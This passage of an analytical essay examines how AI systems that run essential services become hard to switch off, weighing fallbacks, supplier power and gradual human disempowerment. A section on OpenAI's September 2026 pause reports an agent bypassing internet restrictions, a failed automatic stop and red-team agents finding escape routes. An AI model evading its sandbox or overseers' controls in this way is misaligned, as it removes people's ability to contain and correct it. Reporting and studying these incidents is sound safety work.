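| 80% | 30 | 600 | 6% |
| 10% | 30 | 2,700 | 27% |
| 80% | 120 | 2,400 | 24% |
| 10% | 120 | 10,800 | Never |

If engineers put the chance of harm at 15%, operators with a 30-day replacement should stop if they have the good fallback and carry on if they have the poor one, and neither choice is reckless. With the poor fallback and a 120-day replacement, stopping would be worse than the harm itself, so operators would have reason to keep running the system even if they knew it would cause that harm. This is complete lock-in, even though the system is no more dangerous than before and its off switch still works.

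The calculation assumes that switching off the system prevents all the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why it might not. Other copies may still be running, perhaps in another organisation or country, and people or other software may already have acted on the system's output. If stopping prevents only half of the loss, the 6% and 27% thresholds double to 12% and 54%.

It also assumes that the people who decide bear both costs. Suppose the operator loses the full value of the interrupted service but would bear only a fifth of the harm, or 2,000. With the good fallback and a 30-day replacement, stopping now is worthwhile for the operator only if the chance of harm is above 30%. With the poor fallback it is never worthwhile, because the operator would lose 2,700 by stopping, more than its 2,000 share of the harm. Making operators liable for harm to others would bring their decision closer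 to what is best for everyone.

Operators can sometimes pause the service for a day to investigate, instead of choosing between carrying on and replacing it. The pause costs 20 with the good fallback and 90 with the poor one. A 2% chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 200, so even operators with the poor fallback should pause if a day is enough to find out whether the danger is real and the system restarts easily.

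### Countries that have stopped something essential

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down the reactors that had produced more than a quarter of its electricity, and by May 2012 none was running. After the rolling blackouts that followed the earthquake, Japan avoided further blackouts by burning more oil, coal and gas, partly in old power stations that had stood idle, and by asking people to save electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, found that the shutdown still did harm, because higher electricity prices led people to use less energy and more of them died in very cold weather.

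Britain gave up coal more slowly. Coal produced about 40% of its electricity in 2012, and the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024, after wind farms and other sources had taken over.

Both cases weaken the comparison between AI and a power grid. Switching off a whole grid would be disastrous, but operators can remove even a large part of one if they have spare capacity or enough time. The comparison would be more worrying if many services used the same AI model, because nobody could then withdraw the model one service at a time after finding a dangerous fault.

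Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AIs would end up with effective control. This doesn't follow merely from a system being too disruptive to switch off. People could lose control without any machine gaining it if, for example, they could no longer stop a set of interdependent pricing and scheduling programs that each pursue a narrow target.

Lock-in is also hard to tell from satisfaction. A council that has gone ten years without using its right to switch off the water software may be afraid to, or may have had no reason to. The council could find out by asking its engineers, before anything goes wrong, how likely harm would have to be for them to switch the software off. If they would need to be nearly certain of harm, the right is worth very little.

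### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports.

Even stopping the single run had taken longer than planned. It should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A month earlier, Forlini (2026) had described OpenAI's new procedures in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Under these procedures, staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert was false; otherwise,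 they had to pause the run.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from the incident, since OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September. OpenAI does not plan to resume training the model involved in the incident.

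OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI reported that it had fixed these flaws and that none gave agents an easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. The pause was useful in itself because it gave OpenAI a better idea of how dangerous it would be to carry on.

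The pause probably hurt OpenAI and its investors most. After an earlier pause that summer, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also risked falling behind its main rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two leading companies might now release models on different timetables, just as both were preparing to go public. Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its own report were followed.

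OpenAI's September pause in training its latest models is some evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts it as the company's second pause in three months and reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. In September OpenAI also repeated a commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but noted that the summer pause had not halted all of its research.

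But the pause is weak evidence about systems that people live on. OpenAI later described what it had resumed as training and internal use, which suggests that customers could still use its existing products. Delaying a new model does not cut off a household's food or water. The pause disrupted the public very little, much like stopping a service that has an almost perfect fallback. A much harder test would be an AI company having to withdraw a model that hospitals and water companies were already using, with no replacement ready.

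### What remains after a system is switched off

Even a successful shutdown may not restore what the system replaced. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls what the system leaves behind in an organisation "AI debris". Staff may keep using the system's categories as informal rules. Its old decisions remain in the records, where they can distort new ones. The workflow has a gap where the system used to be, and the people who once did the work may have left or lost the skill.

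Frimpong's best-documented case is from the Netherlands. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The program counted dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 cases, youth-protection services took children from their homes as a result. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, more than a year after the program stopped. According to government reports from 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

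This shows that harm can long outlast a program, but most of the harm in this case came from what the authority did to families, and little came from the difficulty of working without the program. Evidence on that difficulty is thin. Frimpong also discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it penalised women, and acknowledges that nobody has published an independent account of how three years with the tool affected Amazon's later hiring. He proposes a checklist for withdrawing AI systems. An organisation would keep a record of the decisions a system influenced, review what went wrong, give people a way to challenge those decisions and name someone responsible for the aftermath.

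### Ranking what a service depends on

An organisation can do more to limit the disruption of switching off a system if it acts before anything goes wrong. Shelby, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, proposes a method for banks and other regulated firms. His premise is that even when an AI system is accurate, fair and well documented, a service can stop when the system does if nothing can replace it.

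A firm first draws up a dependency map listing every AI component that each important service relies on. These maps are often incomplete, because a product the firm bought for another reason may contain AI. The firm then ranks each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. The table adds examples from the town's waterworks.

| Tier | Type of component | What Shelby recommends | Example in the town |
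|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no workable substitute | Plan an exit, tell the board and try to create a substitute | Pump software that nobody can replace by hand |
| 2 | Critical, but with a substitute or a reduced service | Limit the disruption and rehearse the changeover | The same software, with a trained crew |
| 3 | Less critical, with no substitute | Contain it and watch whether it becomes critical | A program that predicts leaks |
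| 4 | Less critical and easy to replace | Carry out ordinary checks | A chatbot for billing questions |

The pump software appears in two tiers because its tier depends on the crew as much as on the software itself. Shelby makes the same point about a bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers. If the bank keeps a contact centre with enough staff, the assistant belongs in tier 2. As the bank cuts those staff to save money, the assistant moves towards tier 1, even though its software stays the same.

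Next, the firm decides how much disruption each service can tolerate, which regulators call an impact tolerance. For the town, it would be close to *T*, the time that people can manage without water. Shelby adds a limit on errors. A lender, for example, would decide in advance how inaccurate its credit model can become before staff must treat it as having failed. Without such a limit, staff could keep debating whether a slowly worsening system is bad enough to stop.

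Fallbacks are the most important part of the method and, Shelby thinks, the part that firms neglect most. He writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but he counts it only if people still practise the work without the AI. (How quickly unused skills fade is less certain, as the mixed results from colonoscopy show.)

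Finally, the firm adds up everything it gets from each supplier. A bank might use one company's model to answer customers, analyse documents and help its own staff. Even if none of these uses is critical, losing all of them in one morning could be. Shelby recommends building software so the firm can swap one company's model for another's. This would also help if a supplier cut off access, though the second model would need to run on different infrastructure to protect against a shared failure.

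### What the financial rules require

Banks in the UK and the EU already have legal duties of this kind, which apply to AI as they do to other technology.

- **UK operational-resilience rules.** Firms must identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each and map what it depends on. They must also show that they can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The transition period ended in 2025.
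- **The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).** Since January 2025, financial firms have had to manage their technology risks, report serious incidents, test their systems and control the risks from suppliers. European authorities also oversee the most critical technology suppliers.
- **The UK's Critical Third Parties regime.** The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system's stability or public confidence in it, which brings that supplier under the regulators' rules. In July 2026 Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud companies as something that commentators expected.

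These rules exist to keep services running, but they could also make it easier to stop an AI system. A bank that can process payments while its AI supplier is down can also process them after switching the AI off as a precaution. But as Shelby describes them, the rules don't require a firm to keep a method that works without AI. They also cover only finance, so the town's waterworks would need separate rules.

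There is little evidence that this approach works. Shelby's three cases are invented, and he reports no results from firms that have adopted his method. He accepts that the method's rankings are matters of judgement, that firms cannot easily monitor an outside company's model, and that no firm can see how many others depend on the same supplier.

The legal rules are too recent to have much of a record, and regulators could learn more from drills than from a few years without incidents. They could order a sample of banks, without warning, to run a service for a day without its AI, and publish how many managed it. This would show which planned fallbacks don't work, and repeating the drill would show whether the rules were helping.

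### Paying for capacity that stands idle

A fallback can cost more than it saves. The service in the earlier example is worth 36,500 a year. Suppose raising its fallback from 10% to 80% costs 1% of that, or 365 a year.

- If the service fails for 30 days once in twenty years, the better fallback saves 2,100 each time, or 105 a year.
- If operators face a 15% chance of harm once in ten years, those with the poor fallback carry on, with an expected loss of 1,500, while those with the good one stop at a cost of 600. That saves 900, or 90 a year.

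The better fallback saves a total of 195 a year, so it is not worth its cost of 365. For many ordinary services, it makes sense to accept some lock-in and spend the money on something else. A town that kept a spare crew for every program it used would have less money left for its schools and clinics.

Essential services are different, because people pay far less for them than they would lose without them. If people lose ten times the daily price of a service for each day without it, the better fallback saves 21,000 in every 30-day failure, or 1,050 a year on average, which is almost three times what it costs. But a precautionary stop also becomes much more expensive, at 6,000 even with the better fallback, so the system would still be hard to switch off.

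A small fallback may solve much of this problem if it covers essential needs. People in Britain each use roughly 140 litres of water a day at home, but a tenth of that is enough for drinking, cooking and some washing. A town that could deliver this much without its software could switch the software off without putting most residents' health at risk, though it would have no water to spare for cars and gardens and would need another plan for large fires.

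Organisations can also put spare capacity to use. Contact-centre staff can handle the complicated calls every day, and a waterworks crew can run one district by hand each week. This lowers the cost of keeping the spare capacity and regularly tests the fallback, although the staff may be busy with other work in an emergency.

A firm that pays for a fallback has higher costs than rivals that don't, and customers will rarely notice the difference until something fails. Firms are therefore likely to cut back on voluntary fallbacks wherever competition is strong. A rule requiring every firm to keep a fallback removes the disadvantage at home, but foreign competitors may still be free to operate without one.

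## Who controls what everyone needs

A town with a trained crew can also bargain. If the firm behind its water software doubles the price, the town can refuse, because both sides know it could run the pumps by hand while it looked for another supplier. A town without a crew has to pay, because whoever controls an essential supply can withdraw it or set terms for the people who depend on it.

Until now, most people have had some bargaining power, because factory owners need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In a machine-run economy, owners and governments might need far fewer of these people and would have less reason to listen to them. People can lose this bargaining power without depending on a supplier that can cut them off, and they can depend on such a supplier while keeping their bargaining power. A government can ignore jobless citizens while many bakeries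 compete to sell them bread, and a cloud company can cut off a customer in a country where everybody has a job.

### What a supplier can demand

Suppose the town pays its software firm 100 a year. A rival would charge 80, but switching would cost 300, or 30 a year spread over ten years. The firm can raise its price to 110 before the town would save money by switching. If switching cost only 50, the limit would be 85. Competition therefore protects customers less when switching costs more.

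When a supplier withdraws altogether, time matters more than price. People go short only if getting a substitute takes longer than the notice period plus the time they can do without. A town that has two days of stored water and needs 90 days to install new software for its pumps would have no problem with three months' notice. If the supplier cut it off overnight and nobody could work the pumps, the town would be without water for 88 days.

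A few companies supply much of what a machine-run economy would need. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. The authority blamed technical obstacles and the fees that providers charge for moving data out, though some customers surely stayed because they were satisfied.

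The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, although Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced chips, for both Nvidia and its rivals, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A buyer who splits an order between Nvidia and a competitor may therefore still depend on TSMC for both.

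Frontier models have more suppliers, but those suppliers are in few countries. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They call countries that have advanced chips under their own jurisdiction "Compute North" and those that must rent them "Compute South".

Market share is only a rough guide to a company's power, which also depends on how easily customers can replace it. A company with 60% of a market has little power over customers who can replace it in an hour. A tiny firm could dictate terms to a town if nobody else understood the pumps the town relied on.

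### Suppliers that have cut people off

Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Elon Musk refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, where Ukrainian sea drones were trying to attack the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this.

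Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. It cited three people familiar with the order, while SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even on the undisputed facts, the owner of a private company made a wartime decision that a government would normally make, and Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to.

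In the case of the International Criminal Court, a government used its power over a supplier. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court as a whole, but has acknowledged a process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Later that year the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package from Germany. Even if Microsoft had wanted to keep Khan as a customer, it would have had to obey American law, so a second American supplier would not have helped him much.

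Commercial rivalry played a larger part in OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced plans to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

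OpenAI also gave a reason that sounds more like safety. It argued that more capable models brought a new level of accountability for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra, and said it would not supply any future models to Cursor. That reason may be sincere, but OpenAI was also withholding its best product from a competitor, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason drove the decision.

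OpenAI's planned cut-off would do Cursor limited harm. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor. Developers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed. Truell still complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Cursor's customers had done nothing to provoke the decision, and the main change was in who owned Cursor.

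OpenAI has also been cut off by a competitor. AI Central's newsletter article *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly considering buying Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing ones.

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, lost its permits for a clearer safety reason. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials thought the company had misrepresented what happened, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Just over a year later its owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business for commercial reasons.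 Passengers lost the service either way, but only the safety decision gave Cruise something to fix to get its permits back.

The right protection depends on why a service is cut off. Long notice periods help when the decision is commercial, but they would not have helped Khan, who needed a supplier outside American jurisdiction. Notice could be harmful when a service is dangerous, but a supplier that wants to skip it for safety reasons should have to show its evidence to someone independent.

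None of these cut-offs left a population without food or water, but they show that suppliers and governments do use this power. They also show that the damage depends heavily on whether substitutes are available.

### When rulers and owners no longer need people

Substitutes protect people as customers, but customers need money, and most people get theirs from work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if machines took over that work. Their hypothesis is that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any machine trying to seize power. They make six claims:

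1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems responsive partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines supply the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
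4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others. For example, firms that grow rich through automation can lobby for laws that let them automate more.
6. If people lose influence over all these systems together, they could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to stay alive.

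A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the shopper earns a wage to spend. None of them has to care about the others. Kulveit and colleagues think many political rights also depend on self-interest. Governments needed educated workers and willing soldiers, so they had reason to provide schools and extend the vote.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on pensions and rarely dare to cut them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and workers expect to become pensioners. So people can keep influence without working, at least in a country where most other adults still work.

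Votes could replace the leverage that people lose as workers when machines take over their work. In a hypothetical example, a government collects 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on work, and citizens demand a reform that would cost it 10. If a strike would cut taxes on work by a quarter, refusing would cost the government 15, so it agrees to the reform. After automation, only 8 of the 100 comes from taxes on work, so the same strike would cost the government only 2, and it refuses.

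Now suppose that refusing also raises the government's chance of losing the next election by 30 percentage points, and that ministers value staying in office at 50. Refusing then brings an expected loss of 15 from the election alone, and the government gives way even though it could ignore the strike. But this works only if ministers who lose an election have to leave office.

At present, a government that cancels an election needs officials, police and soldiers to go along with it, and some may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and weapons could remove this check, and they expect AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest. If they are right, the vote may depend on the state's need for soldiers who can disobey, so automating the police and army is more worrying for democracy than automating farms.

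### Losing a share and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may stay rich or get richer while machines and their owners make a growing share of the decisions. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy produces more than ever.

Suppose the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the income of ordinary people rises from 50 to 100. They have twice as much to spend, but their share of the economy has fallen from a half to a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues consider this outcome an enormous loss, even though many people would accept it, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources towards goals it had chosen.

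A relative loss can also become an absolute one when supply is fixed. If everyone competes for the same land and each group gets land in proportion to its spending, ordinary people's share falls from a half to a tenth even though their income has doubled. They could buy more films and furniture but would have less land to grow food on. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of competition for land, energy and raw materials, and add that firms might stop maintaining supply chains for human needs if machines and their owners were better customers.

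They do not measure how far any of this has gone, but they suggest what researchers could track, including AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Until someone collects such figures, the hypothesis rests mainly on argument and historical comparison.

### What oil states show

One comparison Kulveit and colleagues draw is with rentier states, which fund themselves largely with income from oil or other resources instead of taxes. They use it to illustrate how a government can become less answerable to its citizens, but they do not test it. Political scientists have studied for decades whether resource income has this effect, and they disagree.

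*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. It also found some evidence that their governments used the money to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for repression. But countries with oil differ from others in many ways that might also explain the pattern. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them less democratic.

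Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began only around the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started keeping the profits. If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the money and not just on whether a country has oil. Ownership would matter for AI too, since a government that owned the machines would be in a different position from one that had to tax powerful private owners.

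Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the problem. It was already a stable democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969. Its parliament set up a fund for the revenue, and under the current guideline governments spend about 3% of the fund's value in an average year. In recent budgets, that money has paid for roughly a fifth to a quarter of public spending.

But Norway still needs its people, since most adults of working age have jobs and the government collects a great deal from taxes on wages and purchases. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can absorb a huge income from resources while its citizens keep their leverage as workers. Nobody knows whether the government would stay as responsive if they lost that leverage.

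The richest Gulf states come closer to that situation. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have high average incomes, free schooling and health care, and often a government job, and they pay no tax on their wages. But they have much less say over who rules them. Their position resembles relative disempowerment, but it is not evidence that citizens will end up poor when the state doesn't need their taxes.

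Workers whom an economy needs have leverage only if they can withhold their work together. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates and do most of the work. Both economies would stop without them, but employers can replace any one worker, and the governments can deport those who organise.

Rulers who do not need taxes may still fear a revolt. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. An oil state also relies on human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A state with automated forces might not face that risk, so in this respect the comparison with oil states could be too optimistic.

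### Whether people could keep control

Some legal scholars think voters would still have enough power. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own but AI systems would run. A digital certificate would trace each of an A-corp's actions to a human owner. One objection is that successful A-corps could control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps they may go to the few firms that develop the technology.

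Arbel and colleagues add that people would keep the vote and could use it to tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behaviour. They could also require developers to train models in different ways, so that the models don't all share the same goals. The proposal would make AI companies easier to govern, since officials can't tax or punish an owner they can't identify. But Arbel and colleagues assume that elections will keep working, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

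Redistribution may even add to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxes machines and pays everyone an income, it will support its citizens instead of relying on their support, which gives it economic leverage over them. They expect taxes and limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps, because firms have a strong incentive to evade them and countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind others. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

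The most detailed reply to them so far, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises several gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. He argues that the scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows things down, and that they portray the public as onlookers. The scenarios also have AI spreading in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, the European Union and China already regulate it differently.

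Jedlička expects conflict instead. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. He thinks many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may organise better than earlier workers did. People whose living depends on AI companies could form an opposing bloc to defend those companies.

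His criticism is convincing against a smooth and uniform decline, but it gives less reason to think that people would keep their influence. The machine-breakers lost, and Irwin and colleagues describe how British real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after nearly five months, but they had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. Protesters would not have that leverage after full automation. Jedlička himself accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

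Both papers suggest that people's expectations about AI could change how it develops or how quickly it replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and firms have less reason to invest in skills that machines may soon replace, which speeds up the replacement. Jedlička calls the opposite possibility a "social singularity", in which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of very powerful AI that they redirect or stop its development. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people expect to lose their jobs one at a time or all at once.

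Competition protects customers more reliably than it protects citizens. Cursor could turn to Anthropic when OpenAI withdrew. But if a hundred automated firms compete to supply bread, none of them needs bakers, and people without an income can't influence anyone by choosing where to buy it.

People may not be able to keep their influence just by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and power, yet entrepreneurs gradually overtook them.

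A citizens' fund that pays out part of its returns will own a shrinking share of the machines if private investors earn the same return and reinvest all of it. Suppose the fund and the investors each own half of all machines, which return 15% a year. The fund pays two thirds of its return to citizens and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 5% a year. After 20 years, the fund and its payments are about 2.7 times as large, but private holdings are 16 times as large, and the fund's share has fallen from 50% to 14%. The fund could keep its half by reinvesting everything too, but then it would pay citizens nothing.

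Aristocrats did not become poor as a class, and few people would regret their loss of power. Citizens with a shrinking share could also vote to tax the investors. So ownership may protect people's standard of living for a long time, but it protects their influence only if they can also defend it politically.

### Who would hold power under each remedy

**Competition rules** give power to customers who want to leave a supplier. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. *Anarchist Automation* proposes a stricter standard, under which every essential system would have at least two versions that can operate independently, and no supplier could withhold the data, keys or hardware people need to switch. This would lower the price a supplier can demand, but it would not help people who have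 no money.

**Public ownership** puts the supply under a government that voters can replace. It suits services that cannot easily have competitors, such as piped water. But if the same government also paid everyone's income and ran an automated police force, people would depend on it for nearly everything.

Cooperatives spread control more widely. The Spanish energy cooperative Som Energia has more than 80,000 members, and the Mondragon group has about 70,000 worker-owners. According to *Anarchist Automation*, worker cooperatives tend to pay slightly less than other firms but keep people employed in downturns. If automation let five technicians run a city's power supply, a worker cooperative would give control to those five, while a customer cooperative would give every household a vote.

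**Citizens' funds** give people an income, but not much control over the companies they partly own. Even Norway's fund, one of the largest investors in the world, holds on average only about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, which is rarely enough to decide what a company does. People also depend on politicians not to cut the payments, and an Alaskan governor halved that state's dividend.

**Token taxes** raise money for the country where people use AI. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and many AI companies charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage to that charge. Because the tax depends on where the user is, a country in the Compute South could collect it even if it has no data centres. Businesses would not pay it on AI that they use to make other things, and small AI companies would be exempt.

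Collecting a token tax would be hard. An AI company could report fewer tokens than it processed, so Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company check the figures against its own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard rate for each type of model, an idea taken from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open its model to auditors, which they concede is the only method that would work for now. Firms that run their own models could avoid the tax. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services, though a large group of countries would be harder to intimidate.

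The plan would also make cloud companies into tax inspectors, although some of them develop models themselves. The tax can't support a population without wages. If households live entirely on government payments, a 10% tax on the part they spend on AI returns only a small fraction of those payments, and the rest would have to come from the machines' owners. Irwin and colleagues intend the tax for a stage at which people are still the main consumers, so this is more a limit on how long it could work than a flaw in the design.

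Anyone can download and run an **open model**. Its developer can't withdraw copies people already have, so an open model would have protected Cursor's customers from OpenAI's decision. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Users still need chips or a cloud company to run open models. Open models would also undermine a token tax, because firms could run them privately and there would be no bill to tax.

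**Local production** reduces the number of people who can cut a community off. A village with solar panels and batteries can keep its clinic running when the national grid fails or its owner makes demands. *Anarchist Automation* points out that the village would still depend on the few manufacturers of panels, batteries and inverters. This dependence is milder if the equipment works without its maker's permission, because panels last for decades, which leaves time to find another supplier. But small-scale production can cost more, and poor communities may not be able to afford it.

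| Remedy | Who gains power | Who could still cut people off or stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Competition rules | Customers who can pay | A supplier that all the competitors share |
| Public ownership | Voters, through the government | The government |
| Customer cooperatives | Members | Makers of equipment and software |
| Citizens' funds | Residents, as recipients | Politicians |
| Token taxes | Governments of countries that use AI | Those governments, and firms that avoid the tax |
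| Open models | Anyone with enough computing power | Chip makers and cloud companies |
| Local production | Communities that can afford it | Equipment makers, though slowly |

Competition rules, open models and local production mainly limit suppliers' power. Public ownership, funds and taxes can replace lost wages, but they give governments more to control. A country could combine these measures so that no single body controls everything. For example, a national fund could pay people an income while local cooperatives supplied their electricity and several companies competed to run the software.

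People will find it easier to win such arrangements while others still need their work. Irwin and colleagues make this argument for passing a token tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Norway's parliament passed the law creating its oil fund in 1990, six years before the government made its first deposit.

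## Whether good supply is enough if someone else controls it

All these remedies guard against a controller who might withhold what people need or demand too much for it. Suppose instead that one company supplies the town's water, food, heat and medicine, its systems never fail, and its managers will always wish the residents well. Some philosophers think something would still be wrong, though they disagree about what.

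### The argument from domination

A Roman slave with a kind master might do as he pleased all day, but he was still a slave. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom on this thought, which he calls republican because it goes back to the Roman republic. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. For the town, the argument runs as follows:

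1. People are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their most important choices.
2. The company has that power, because the residents cannot live without what it supplies.
3. The company's goodwill does not check its power, because the company decides whether to stay kind.
4. The residents are therefore unfree, however well the company treats them.

Pettit defends the opening premise against Isaiah Berlin, who compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Berlin saw that all the doors must be open, including those a person doesn't want to use. Otherwise prisoners could free themselves just by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut any door at any moment, because people would then be walking through with the doorkeeper's permission.

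The company could interfere with residents without turning off their water. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove an option, penalise it, mislead someone about it, or credibly threaten any of these. A resident can now criticise the company and keep her water. If the company began cutting off its critics' water, she would lose that option, though she could still criticise the company.

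Pettit objects to this kind of power only when it affects what he calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, meeting others, moving house and changing jobs. If the company could turn off only lawn sprinklers, few people would change what they said to please it. Under his "eyeball test", people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to their power.

The argument also depends on the company's power being unchecked. Pettit thinks a state can govern without dominating its citizens if they share control of it equally, through elections, courts, independent media and laws that limit officials. If the residents had similar control over the company, the argument would fail, even if none of them could run the pumps. The argument is about who controls a machine-run economy and on what terms, so better service would not answer it.

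### A power that nobody will use

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that power matters to freedom only because people might use it. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* gives their main claim as the view that how free people are now depends partly on the probability that others will interfere with them later. Goldwater explains that they treat a slave's unfreedom as depending on how likely interference is, which is a fact about the world and not part of what slavery means.

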